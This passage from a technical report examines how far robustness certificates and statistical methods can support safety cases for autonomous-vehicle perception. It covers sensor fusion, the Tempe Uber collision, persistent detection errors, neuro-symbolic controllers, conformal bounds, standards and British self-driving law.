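Adding radar doesn't remove the problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs with eight kinds of changes to the images and three to the radar data. Moderate changes to the camera images caused severe errors, while changes to the radar data had less effect. This suggests that the networks relied mainly on the camera, even when the radar data was still good.

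### Oxford's work with several sensors

Oxford's verification researchers do not appear to have published a certificate for a network that fuses sensors. Their work does extend beyond images, since Kwiatkowska and Zhang's review also cites their guarantees for text classifiers, fairness and Bayesian networks.

The university's robotics researchers have instead built and tested systems that use radar. The Mobile Autonomy grant funded Newman's part in *Distant Vehicle Detection Using Radar and Vision* (2019), which combines radar with camera images. *The Oxford Radar RobotCar Dataset* (2019) added radar to the university's recordings of city driving, and *OORD* (2024) provides radar recordings from off-road routes. Other Oxford studies used radar to measure a vehicle's own movement and to recognise places it had visited.

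This work could help with common causes of failure, because radar works better in rain and fog than cameras and lidar do. In the earlier example, if the two sensors shared only a hundredth of their failures instead of a tenth, they would both miss an obstacle about once in 5,000 times instead of once in 900. But a developer would have to measure the shared fraction. To show with 95% confidence that both sensors miss the same obstacle less than once in 10,000 times, a test would need about 30,000 separate obstacles with no joint misses.

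### Matching, calibration and timing

Even late fusion can lose a guarantee in the software that connects the sensors. Many systems accept a detection only if the camera's box and the lidar's box overlap enough. Suppose each network has a certificate guaranteeing that the network's box overlaps the true one by at least 50%. The camera's box could cover the left half of a pedestrian and the lidar's box the right half. Both certificates would hold, but the boxes would not overlap at all, and the software might treat them as two unconfirmed objects.

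Calibration errors have a similar effect. If the software's record of the camera's direction is wrong by 1°, a lidar point 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to one side of its true position in the image. A pedestrian's lidar points can then line up with the road beside the pedestrian, even when both sensors are recording accurately.

Even if a certificate guarantees a camera detection, the detection can arrive too late to be useful when the fusion software is waiting for the lidar. Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, studied Apollo, a driving system whose fusion software waits for each lidar scan before adding data from other sensors. A system that has to process ten frames a second drops any frame that takes longer than 100 milliseconds. The researchers' small changes to point clouds produced extra detections, which slowed lidar processing by up to 11.5 milliseconds on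 average and increased the share of dropped frames by 9%. The predicted paths of other road users became less accurate as a result.

### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the collision. Neither the sensors nor the software reported a fault.

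The system kept changing its classification of her, however, as the table shows. "Other" means an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
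| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Radar estimated the woman's speed, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object with no known speed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the system's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

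The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres away, too close to stop within Uber's limits on braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could have prevented the collision, because the car was then about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits.

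A single-frame certificate does not address this failure. The network could have been locally robust on every frame, returning "vehicle" for all small changes to one frame and "bicycle" for all small changes to the next. A guarantee that at least one sensor would always report an object would not have helped either, because the system did detect her. The system needed a guarantee about the whole sequence, that a new label never erases an object's measured movement. Since this depends on a rule in the tracking software rather than learned weights, conventional verification could in principle check it.

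The NTSB also found serious failures outside the software. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The investigators criticised Uber's poor oversight of its operators and inadequate safety culture.

After the collision, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and removed the one-second delay. The company then ran a newer version on the recorded sensor data. In this simulation, the system identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking with more than four seconds left. The new version included other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

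## From perception errors to the motion of the vehicle

The Tempe collision showed that a system can keep detecting a person and still fail to stop in time. To draw a conclusion about a whole drive, an engineer has to know how errors in successive frames are related and how the car responds to them.

### Ten missed frames

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and could first detect it from 50 metres away. The car processes ten frames a second, so it moves 2 metres per frame. Once it detects the obstacle, it brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared and stops after 20² / (2 × 7.5), or 26.7 metres. To stop at least 5 metres short of the obstacle, it has to start braking at least 31.7 metres away. The network therefore has ten chances to detect the obstacle in time, at 50 metres, 48 metres and so on down to 32 metres. If it misses the obstacle in all ten frames,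 the car stops too close or hits it.

Now suppose the network misses such obstacles in 1% of test frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But the cause of a miss, such as an unusual paint colour or a low sun behind the obstacle, may last for the whole approach. Every approach that starts with a miss then continues with nine more, so the probability of ten in a row is 1%, even though the miss rate per frame is the same.

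Most real systems probably lie in between. If a miss is followed by another miss with probability r, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × r⁹.

| Probability r that another miss follows | Average run of misses | Probability of ten misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1 frame | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 1 in 51,200 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 1 in 258 |
| 1 (fully persistent) | Whole approach | 1 in 100 |

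Local robustness doesn't reduce r and may increase it. If a network misses an obstacle and is locally robust at that image, it will miss the obstacle again whenever the next frame falls inside the same perturbation set.

Let r be the probability that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next. Researchers can estimate r from labelled video, but not from a test set of unrelated photographs, which has no successive frames. In 10,000 frames of video, a 1% miss rate produces about 100 misses. About one of them will come directly before another miss if misses are independent, and about 90 will if r is 0.9.

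Engineers can also count whole approaches. By the same calculation as for crash-free drives, about 300 approaches without ten straight misses are enough to reject the fully persistent case with 95% confidence. However, no feasible number of approaches could directly confirm a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The approaches have to involve different obstacles, roads and weather, because a thousand frames of one parked lorry count as only one approach.

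Some models include persistence from the start. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents missed detections with a continuous-time Markov chain, which switches between states at random moments. A detector that loses an object therefore keeps missing it for some time. The paper uses this model to prove that the motion of certain controlled vehicles remains stable. The switching rates still have to come from data about successive frames.

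### Errors that change the next image

Errors also affect what the camera sees next. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) divides a vehicle into its dynamics f, its controller g and its perception module h. If x is the vehicle's state and e describes the environment, one step of the closed loop is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

In the paper's lane-keeping example, the state includes the car's position, speed, heading and distance from the lane centre. The car is safe if it never enters a set of unsafe states, such as those outside the lane.

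The car's position depends on how perception errors vary over time, as well as on their size. Let x be the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, and let the network's estimate be x + b, where b is the error. In each frame, the controller moves the car left by a fifth of the estimated distance, so the new position is x − 0.2(x + b). If b is always 10 centimetres, the car settles 10 centimetres to the left of the centre. If b instead varies independently from frame to frame, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the errors mostly cancel, and the car's position has a standard deviation of about 3.3 centimetres.

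The error can also depend on where the car is. Suppose the network was trained only on images taken near the lane centre and outputs zero whenever the car is more than half a metre from it. If a gust of wind pushes the car that far, the controller does nothing to bring it back. A test on images from well-centred driving would not reveal this failure.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* proposes correcting the network's output while the vehicle is moving. Experts must first choose which environmental factors the correction takes into account, so an important factor they overlook could still cause errors.

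### A parking car that knows how its network errs

Kwiatkowska's group instead put the network itself into a mathematical model of the closed loop. They call such models neuro-symbolic because a neural network handles perception while explicit rules handle decisions. The network assigns the true state one of a finite number of labels, called percepts, and the controller uses that percept to choose an action.

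*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models two cars looking for parking spaces and assumes that both know the full state. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) removes this assumption for a single car. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has to infer the state from incomplete observations.

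The car moves in a 4-by-4-unit car park divided into 16 cells. A network with 14 ReLU neurons takes the car's coordinates as input and outputs a cell. The car can then move one unit up, down, left or right, or park.

The network learned the cells from examples, so its boundaries don't quite match the true ones. The researchers found the boundaries it actually uses by computing its exact preimage. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 14 lines divide a square into at most 106 pieces. Within each piece, the network's scores are linear functions of the coordinates, so the boundary between two labels is straight. The map has 62 polygons, each with one of the 16 labels.

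The car never learns its exact position. It keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the positions it might be in, and updates this belief after every move:

new b(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) × P(s′ | s, a), if the network gives s′ the observed label, and 0 otherwise

Here b(s) is the old probability of position s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the car from s to s′. For continuous positions, an integral replaces the sum.

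For example, suppose the car starts at a horizontal position between 0.5 and 1.5 and moves one unit to the right. It must now be between 1.5 and 2.5. The true boundary between the second and third columns is at 2.0, but the trained network places it at 2.1. If the network outputs the second column, a controller that treated the label as correct would compute a position between 1.5 and 2.0. The neuro-symbolic controller uses the network's actual boundary, so it correctly allows for any position up to 2.1. An error that the map includes therefore doesn't make the controller's position estimate wrong, even if the network repeats it every time.

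The researchers tried two ways of storing a belief. One is a list of possible points with weights, called particles. The other is a set of regions, which takes longer to update but works better if the car's starting position differs slightly from what the controller assumed.

### What the parking values mean

The program looks for a strategy that earns the highest expected reward. The car receives 1,000 points for each time step in which it perceives itself to be in the parking space. Points received after k steps are multiplied by 0.8ᵏ, so parking sooner earns more. The program computes lower and upper bounds on the highest expected reward and narrows them until they differ by at most 0.001.

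For one starting region without obstacles, the lower and upper limits were 2,047.9992 and 2,048.0000. A car that parked at once and stayed there would earn 1,000 / (1 − 0.8), or 5,000 points. Since 5,000 × 0.8⁴ is 2,048, these limits correspond to reaching the space in four moves. In a larger car park with four obstacles, measuring 8 units on each side, the upper limit was 343.5974, which corresponds to twelve moves.

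These totals are very precise, but a high one doesn't necessarily mean the car is safe. When the researchers added an obstacle with a penalty of 1,000 points, the best strategy still allowed a possible collision. With a penalty of 5,000 points, all the paths they generated avoided the obstacle.

For example, suppose a shortcut saves one move, so the car parks after three moves instead of four and gains 512 points (2,560 − 2,048). From one of three equally likely starting points, however, the car hits the obstacle on its first move. With a penalty of 1,000, it loses an average of 0.8 × 1,000 / 3, or 267 points, so the shortcut is still worthwhile. With a penalty of 5,000, the average loss is 1,333 points, which is more than the shortcut gains. Anyone who uses such a strategy has to check separately that it avoids the unsafe states. Yan and colleagues say this check is possible for their case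 studies.

Another weakness of the parking reward is that it depends on the network's label, so a car would still earn the points if the network wrongly located it in the parking space. The obstacle penalty, by contrast, depends on the car's true position.

The computation also grows quickly. The larger car park needs a network of only 15 neurons, but the program took 22 to 35 minutes to solve it and divided the space into a total of 548,000 to 1.4 million regions.

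### A pedestrian who may step out

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) adds a pedestrian. A car approaches a crossing at up to 30 kilometres per hour and can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The pedestrian can move towards the road or back to the roadside.

The car's network receives two successive positions of the pedestrian relative to the car and classifies the person as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The researchers trained it on PIE, a public dataset of pedestrians filmed in traffic. The two positions consist of four numbers, so the regions in the network's preimage are four-dimensional. Some of these regions make intuitive sense. For example, the network usually classifies a pedestrian who is standing still or moving away from the road as unlikely to cross.

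The car observes only its speed and the network's label, and it keeps a belief about where the pedestrian might be. The pedestrian in the model knows everything, including the car's belief, and tries to cause a collision. Real pedestrians don't behave like this, but a strategy that is safe against this one is also safe against any other sequence of the same movements, so there is no need to estimate how often people step out.

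The researchers found safe strategies in many cases. In one simulation, the network recognised early that the pedestrian would cross, and the car avoided a crash. From another starting point, it did so much later, and the program couldn't find a strategy that was always safe. An error that looks minor in a table of classification results, such as "unlikely" instead of "likely" for a few positions, can therefore determine whether a safe strategy exists.

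In this model, even perfect perception wouldn't always let the car stop in time. Its strongest braking is 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 11.6 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour, but the pedestrian is never more than 10 metres ahead. The pedestrian moves at 4.5 metres per second, which is running pace.

The computed bounds are much looser than those for parking. In the first pedestrian case, the program reached its two-hour time limit with a lower bound of 620.54 and an upper bound of 666.67. The paper gives the reward as −200 for a crash and 0 otherwise, which can't produce positive totals. The numbers fit a reward of 200 for every step without a crash, since each step counts 0.7 times as much as the one before and 200 / (1 − 0.7) is 666.67.

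If that is how the program calculated them, the remaining gap of 46 points is too wide to prove safety, because a car that was certain to have a brief crash after five steps would lose only 200 × 0.7⁵, or about 34 points. The researchers chose starting points from which a crash should be avoidable, so the true value may well equal the upper limit, but the lower limit doesn't prove it.

The same paper includes a game in which a robot pursues an opponent and uses a network to locate itself. When the network was poorly trained, the robot repeatedly mistook its own position and the opponent learned to stay in places the robot would not visit, so the robot did considerably worse.

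### The missing step from pixels

In all of these models, the network receives exact coordinates, so it never has to detect a pedestrian in an image or deal with one who is hidden from view. The same state also always produces the same label. With a real camera, a car in the same place may get one label at noon and another at dusk.

In principle, the state could include the lighting, the weather and everything else that affects the image. The researchers would then need a function that turns this state into pixels, and they would have to compute the preimage of a full camera network. The PREMAP2 results for small patches on traffic signs suggest that this computation would be very difficult.

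Other groups avoid this problem by describing the network's errors instead of its internal calculations. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) count how often the network gives each output for images from each state, and use these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the moving system. They don't analyse the network's weights, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

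They tested this on TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline as it taxis. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so they built a separate model for each kind of lighting.

Darkness usually lasts for a whole run, and pooling the images would hide this important source of persistent errors. If half the runs are dark, the average error rate is 27.4%, and ten independent errors in a row at that rate have a probability of about 2.4 in a million. In a dark run, the probability is 0.4613¹⁰, which gives about 220 in a million over all runs, roughly 90 times as high. Separate models for each lighting condition capture this effect, although they still treat errors in the same lighting as independent.

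### DeepDECS and online verification

DeepDECS, developed mainly at the University of York, uses local robustness while the system is running to assess how far a controller should trust each label. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*.

They first run one or more checks on every input in a test set. One check asks whether the network's confidence is at least 80%, after a correction that makes its confidence scores more realistic. The other asks whether the network is locally robust within an ℓ2 distance of 0.05. They then calculate

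p(k, k′, v) = (class-k inputs that get label k′ and check result v) / (all class-k inputs)

Suppose a robot is on a collision course in 1,000 test cases, and its network wrongly labels the path "clear" in 100 of them. A robot that moves whenever the label is "clear" would collide in 10% of the cases. If 80 of the wrong labels fail the robustness check, a robot that moves only when a "clear" label passes would collide in 2%, although it would also wait more often when the path really is clear.

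DeepDECS puts these probabilities into a model of the whole system and searches for controllers that meet set limits. The researchers tested it on a simulated warehouse robot and on a system that alerts inattentive drivers in a partly automated car. The alert system aims to reduce both risk and annoyance. For each set of checks, the program found the best available trade-offs and measured their average distance from the trade-offs possible with perfect perception.

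| Checks used | Distance from perfect perception |
|---|---|
| None | 300.16 |
| Local robustness | 77.85 |
| Confidence | 48.35 |
| Both | 40.78 |

The robustness check clearly helped, but the confidence check helped more, even though it proves nothing about nearby inputs. Using both checks was only modestly better than using the confidence check alone.

The method assumes that the test set represents what the system will encounter. It also draws a new, independent error each time the controller queries the network. The driver model does this every four seconds, or 675 times in a 45-minute trip. If a driver's glasses interfere with the eye tracker, the same error may recur throughout the trip, and the model would underestimate the risk. Both tested networks receive measurements such as distances, speeds and heart rate, so the study doesn't show how well the approach works with camera images.

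### Detection probabilities with a margin

An error rate from a test set is an estimate, so a safety calculation based on it can be too optimistic. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each rate with a range. They studied emergency braking in the same situation as the example of ten missed frames, where a car starts 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second. Their car brakes only while it detects the obstacle.

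The researchers divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. With 20 bins, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75% to give an overall confidence of 95%. If the network detects the obstacle in all 300 images in a bin, the lower end of that bin's interval is 0.00125^(1/300), or 97.8%.

The detection probability can also change within a bin. The researchers fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls across each bin, and widen that bin's interval by that amount at both ends. A program then finds the lowest probability of safe braking consistent with all the intervals. They prove that the true probability is at least this high, with the chosen confidence, as long as the curve doesn't underestimate the change within any bin.

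They first tested the method with an artificial detector whose true detection probability at distance x is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

This is 18% at 50 metres and 50% at 35 metres. The computed range contained the observed safety probability at every bin width they tried. Without the widening step, it contained that probability only when the bins were very small. They also tested the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA simulator and report that their models were conservative there too, while simpler models were not.

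The artificial detector makes an independent random choice in every frame, so that test can't show what happens when misses persist, but the earlier example can. For a car that keeps braking after its first detection, this curve gives a 0.9% probability of missing the obstacle in all ten frames if the misses are independent. But the detector misses the obstacle in 43% of approaches at 32 metres, and it could miss it at every greater distance in those same approaches. The probability of ten misses could then be as high as 43%, with the same detection rate at each distance.

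The detection probability may take any value within its interval at each step, so the intervals allow for some dependence between steps. They don't cover a detector for which that probability falls below the interval after a series of misses.

### Perception contracts

With a perception contract, the engineer first proves that the vehicle is safe if its perception meets a stated condition, then tries to show that the network meets that condition.

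For the braking car, the contract could be "detect the obstacle in at least one frame between 50 and 32 metres". The stopping-distance calculation proves that this is enough if the brakes perform as assumed. A controller that braked only while the obstacle was detected would need a network that meets a much stricter contract, because a miss after braking had begun would lengthen the stopping distance.

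Contracts also show which certificates would be useful. A proof that the network detects the obstacle in every image taken from 40 metres, under all lighting conditions in the operational design domain, would satisfy this contract by itself, but proving that the network's label is stable under tiny pixel changes would not be enough.

Watson and colleagues object that contracts can't quantify safety when the network fails to meet them. That is a limitation, but a statistical test can still put an upper limit on the risk. If the network meets the contract in 99% of approaches, at most 1% are unsafe. The true share may be lower, because a contract that is stricter than necessary also counts some safe approaches as failures. The 99% has to refer to whole approaches, because a per-frame figure would bring back the problem of persistent misses.

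### Conformal bounds that depend on the state

Conformal prediction uses errors measured in past runs to bound the error in a new one. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle. The engineer records 99 drives, notes the largest error in each, and sorts these 99 numbers. With a probability of at least 95%, the largest error in a new drive will not exceed the 95th smallest number.

The method assumes that the new drive comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or about whether errors in successive frames are independent. The calculation uses the largest error, whether that error lasts for a single frame or a whole drive.

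A single error limit for all distances is often too loose to be useful. If the network is typically wrong by 2 metres when an obstacle is 50 metres away but by only 0.2 metres when it is 10 metres away, the limit has to be large enough to cover the errors at 50 metres. A verifier would have to assume that a nearby obstacle could be 2 metres closer than the network estimates, and might be unable to prove that the car stops in time.

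A state-dependent bound avoids this by dividing each error by its typical size at that distance. Suppose the typical error is 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres and 0.2 metres at a distance of 10. If the largest ratio is taken from each of 99 drives and the 95th smallest of these is 1.3, the limit is 1.3 times the typical error, or 2.6 metres at 50 metres and 0.26 metres at 10. The engineer has to estimate the typical sizes from separate drives, so that the 99 ratios remain a fair sample. A verifier can then compute every path the car could take with errors inside these limits. If all of them are safe, the car is safe in a new drive with a probability of at least 95%.

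Very high confidence requires a great deal of data. With n recorded drives, the method can't guarantee more than n / (n + 1), so a guarantee of 99.9999% needs 999,999 drives. Simulation makes it easier to produce that many, but the result then depends on the simulator, as with the sampled safety probabilities discussed earlier.

The conditions may also change after the guarantee has been calculated. To account for this, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sampled runs, derives a safety guarantee from the model, and then validates the guarantee offline for the setting in which the system will operate. A new controller can cause a similar change even on the same roads, so the engineer has to record new drives and recalculate the limits.

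## What a vehicle safety case can take from a certificate

A developer who wants approval for a self-driving car has to make a safety case, an argument about the whole vehicle that combines many kinds of evidence. It starts with a claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians on dry city streets in daylight", and explains why the evidence supports that claim. The evidence may include proofs about images, results from braking and other tests, and inspections.

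In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), mainly at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, describe a safety argument as a chain. Its links concern the software, the physical properties of the car and its surroundings, and the behaviour of the car's users. Each link needs its own justification, and together the links must imply the safety claim. A mathematical proof can justify a link about software, but a link about a sensor or a wet road needs measurements or expert inspection.

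The alternative is to rely on statistics alone. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, who have about one per 100 million miles. A safety case can reach a conclusion with less driving because it uses knowledge of the design. But experts have to judge whether its argument is convincing, so it lacks the scientific basis of a statistical test.

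### What the standards ask of perception

Four standards are particularly relevant to self-driving cars. The oldest, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. Developers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how severe the injuries could be. The ratings produce a level from A to D, and level D requires the most rigorous development methods.

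*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on workshops with Swedish automotive experts and concludes that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. The edition in force at the time called for code inspections and measurements of structural coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests execute. These methods suit code that people write by hand. In a typical network, a single image runs almost all the code, so a developer could reach nearly full coverage without learning much about the network's behaviour.

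The other three standards fill some of the gaps. According to Ghalan and colleagues, ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole. A broken camera falls under ISO 26262, while a working camera whose network misses a pedestrian in low sun falls under ISO 21448. Most of the failures that robustness certificates address also fall under ISO 21448, because a network that misreads an altered sign is running as its developers built it.

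Formal proof already has a role in checking conventional vehicle software, but Ghalan and colleagues describe it as a method that automotive validation has barely begun to adopt for neural networks. This suggests that developers can currently work to these standards without robustness proofs.

New international rules also centre on the safety case. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, effective from January 2027. One of them is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. They also need an audited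 safety management system, credible test methods and continuous monitoring after launch, according to UN News (2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained network counts under these rules as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer has to validate, verify and assess again. That would include renewing any robustness certificates.

### What British law requires of the whole vehicle

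To pass the "self-driving test" in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody is controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic offence. The transport secretary assesses this for particular locations and circumstances, so a car could pass on motorways but fail in city centres.

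The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves this statement. The government published a draft in June 2026 and, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), took comments until 9 September.

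The draft, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists ten principles about how a vehicle should behave. For example, a vehicle should detect and respond to hazards, adapt to the weather and drive itself only within its design limits. A certificate could support part of the case that a car detects hazards, but none of the principles concerns a network's output for a single image.

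The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics are available only after the cars are on the road.

Most of the Act is due to take effect in late 2027. Until then, companies can apply to run cars without a safety driver under rules set out in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and free from unreasonable risk, whether from malfunctions or from shortcomings in its intended functions. Officials assess this mainly by reviewing the safety case. The company must report certain incidents within 24 hours.

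Passenger services need a permit too. The relevant part of the Act came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). The law firm Jones Day expects the first permits to last at most 12 to 18 months (see its guide, *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme*, 2026).

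Proofs about neural networks don't appear in the pilot scheme's tables of requirements. A company could still include such proofs as evidence in its safety case. It can also propose them in place of a listed assessment method, but must then explain why that method is unsuitable and how the proofs are equivalent.

### How far certificates can limit the error rate

Suppose a developer has certified a network around many reference images. Let C be the set of all inputs that lie in at least one certified neighbourhood. For any input in C, the network is certain to give the certified label. An output can therefore be wrong only if the input lies outside C, or if it lies inside C and the certified label is itself wrong. This gives

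P(wrong output) ≤ P(input outside C) + P(input in C and certified label wrong)

If 5% of inputs lie outside C, and 0.1% lie inside it but have a wrong certified label, the bound is 0.05 + 0.001, or 0.051 per frame.

The verifier proves only that the label can't change within a neighbourhood, so it supplies neither of these numbers. To find the 5%, the developer has to collect new images and count how many fall outside C. To find the 0.1%, people have to check the labels. A certified label can be wrong because the network misclassified the reference image, or because the neighbourhood is so large that it includes images of something else.

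The bound counts every input outside C as an error. If the network were right on 99% of those inputs, the true error rate would be 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.0015. But the 99% figure would have to come from testing, because no certificate covers those inputs.

If C consists of small pixel balls around stored images, 5% is also far too low an estimate for the share of inputs outside C. Even a slight turn of the camera takes a new frame outside the balls, so the share is close to 100% and the bound is useless.

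A car could instead run the verifier on each new frame, as the University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes for DeepDECS. C would then contain every input that passes the check. If 5% of frames failed, a car processing ten frames a second would have to act cautiously about once every two seconds. Verifying a large camera network can also take minutes per frame.

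A developer with enough labelled images from the right roads can get a better estimate by counting the network's errors than by using the inequality. Certificates help when the developer doesn't know how the images will vary within each neighbourhood, for example because an attacker chooses the changes. They can also save labelling work. Once people have confirmed that a label is right for a whole neighbourhood, the developer can measure how many new images fall inside it without labelling each one.

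Even a reliable per-frame error rate is not a crash rate. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so an error rate of 0.051 would mean an average of 1,836 wrong frames an hour. Most of these might be harmless, but a single cause of error that persists for two seconds could be fatal.

The chance of at least one wrong frame in an hour is at most 36,000 times the per-frame rate, even if the errors are related. For this bound to fall below 0.001, the figure Kwiatkowska uses in her example of a crash claim, the per-frame rate would have to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. Confirming that by testing would take about 108 million independent labelled frames without an error. The car could still crash for reasons unrelated to perception.

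### A worked argument about a pedestrian

A safety case can avoid some of these problems by making claims about a car's whole approach to a hazard instead of a single frame. For example, it could claim that on dry city streets in daylight, a car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour) stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane in at least 99.9% of cases.

The car takes up to half a second to start braking and travels up to 5 metres in that time. If it then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 10² / (2 × 5), or 10 metres, to stop. To stop at least 3 metres short of a pedestrian, it has to detect them from at least 18 metres away. If pedestrians are visible from 30 metres, the network has 13 frames to detect them.

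The developer records 3,000 approaches, each with a different pedestrian and place, and builds the argument from these premises:

| Premise | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In every recorded approach, the network reports the pedestrian in at least one frame from 18 to 30 metres away, even if every pixel value in it changes by up to 1% of its range | Proved | Neural network verifier |
| The rest of the software brakes after one report and keeps braking until the car stops | Proved | Conventional software verification |
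| Every recording shows a pedestrian standing in the lane | Measured | People check the recordings |
| The car brakes as quickly and strongly as the calculation requires | Measured | Track tests |
| At least 99.9% of approaches from the same population would pass the verifier's check | Measured, with 95% confidence | No failures in 3,000 random samples |
| Real approaches come from that population, apart from pixel changes of up to 1% | Assumed | Engineering judgement |
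| The pedestrian is visible from 30 metres and doesn't move | Assumed | Conditions attached to the claim |

If all the premises hold, the claim follows with 95% confidence. The certificates extend the test results from the recorded images to every image within 1% of them. This range covers small differences between cameras and attacks that change pixels by at most 1%.

The assumption about real approaches is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose 2% of the pedestrians a car meets are unlike any in the recorded population, perhaps because they use wheelchairs or carry large objects. The argument then guarantees a safe stop in only 97.9% of cases (0.98 × 0.999). Recording a wider range of people would raise that figure, but using a better verifier wouldn't.

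The claim is also modest. A car that met ten such pedestrians a day could hit one every 100 days without contradicting it. Adding a lidar network would help to the extent that the two sensors fail for different reasons. Braking after a single report would probably also cause many unnecessary stops, so the safety case would need a separate argument about them.

Nobody can yet carry out this argument in full, because current verifiers can't handle a full-size pedestrian detector. But the braking calculation, like a perception contract, shows which property would be worth proving.

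### Arguments for and against proofs about networks

Kwiatkowska and Zhang argue that provable guarantees are essential when a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Because certification takes a lot of computation, they recommend it for systems where safety or security is critical, and less demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere. They also assume that safety assurance needs regulated processes and clear accountability.

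The main argument for proof is that testing can cover only a finite number of cases. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Showing an improvement at the usual 5% significance level would take about 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving. They therefore see bound propagation as a complement to simulation and road tests.

This is a good argument for a continuous range of conditions, as in the fog study. It is much weaker for hazards that nobody thought to describe, since a verifier can only analyse inputs that someone has specified. A certificate also wouldn't remove the need for those billions of kilometres of driving, because the number of fatal accidents depends on other drivers, worn tyres and everything else the proof leaves out.

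Jackson and colleagues are more sceptical. They find it unclear what a verifier should prove, because perception has no concise specification. They also pointed out in 2021 that nobody had shown network verification works on an industrial scale. Verifiers have improved since, but the specification problem remains, and proofs over pixel balls don't solve it.

Whether a developer should spend money on a certificate or on more data depends on the hazard. A certificate is the most direct evidence available if the safety case has to rule out small malicious changes to an image. If the concern is an unfamiliar kind of road user, collecting more data is a better use of the money.

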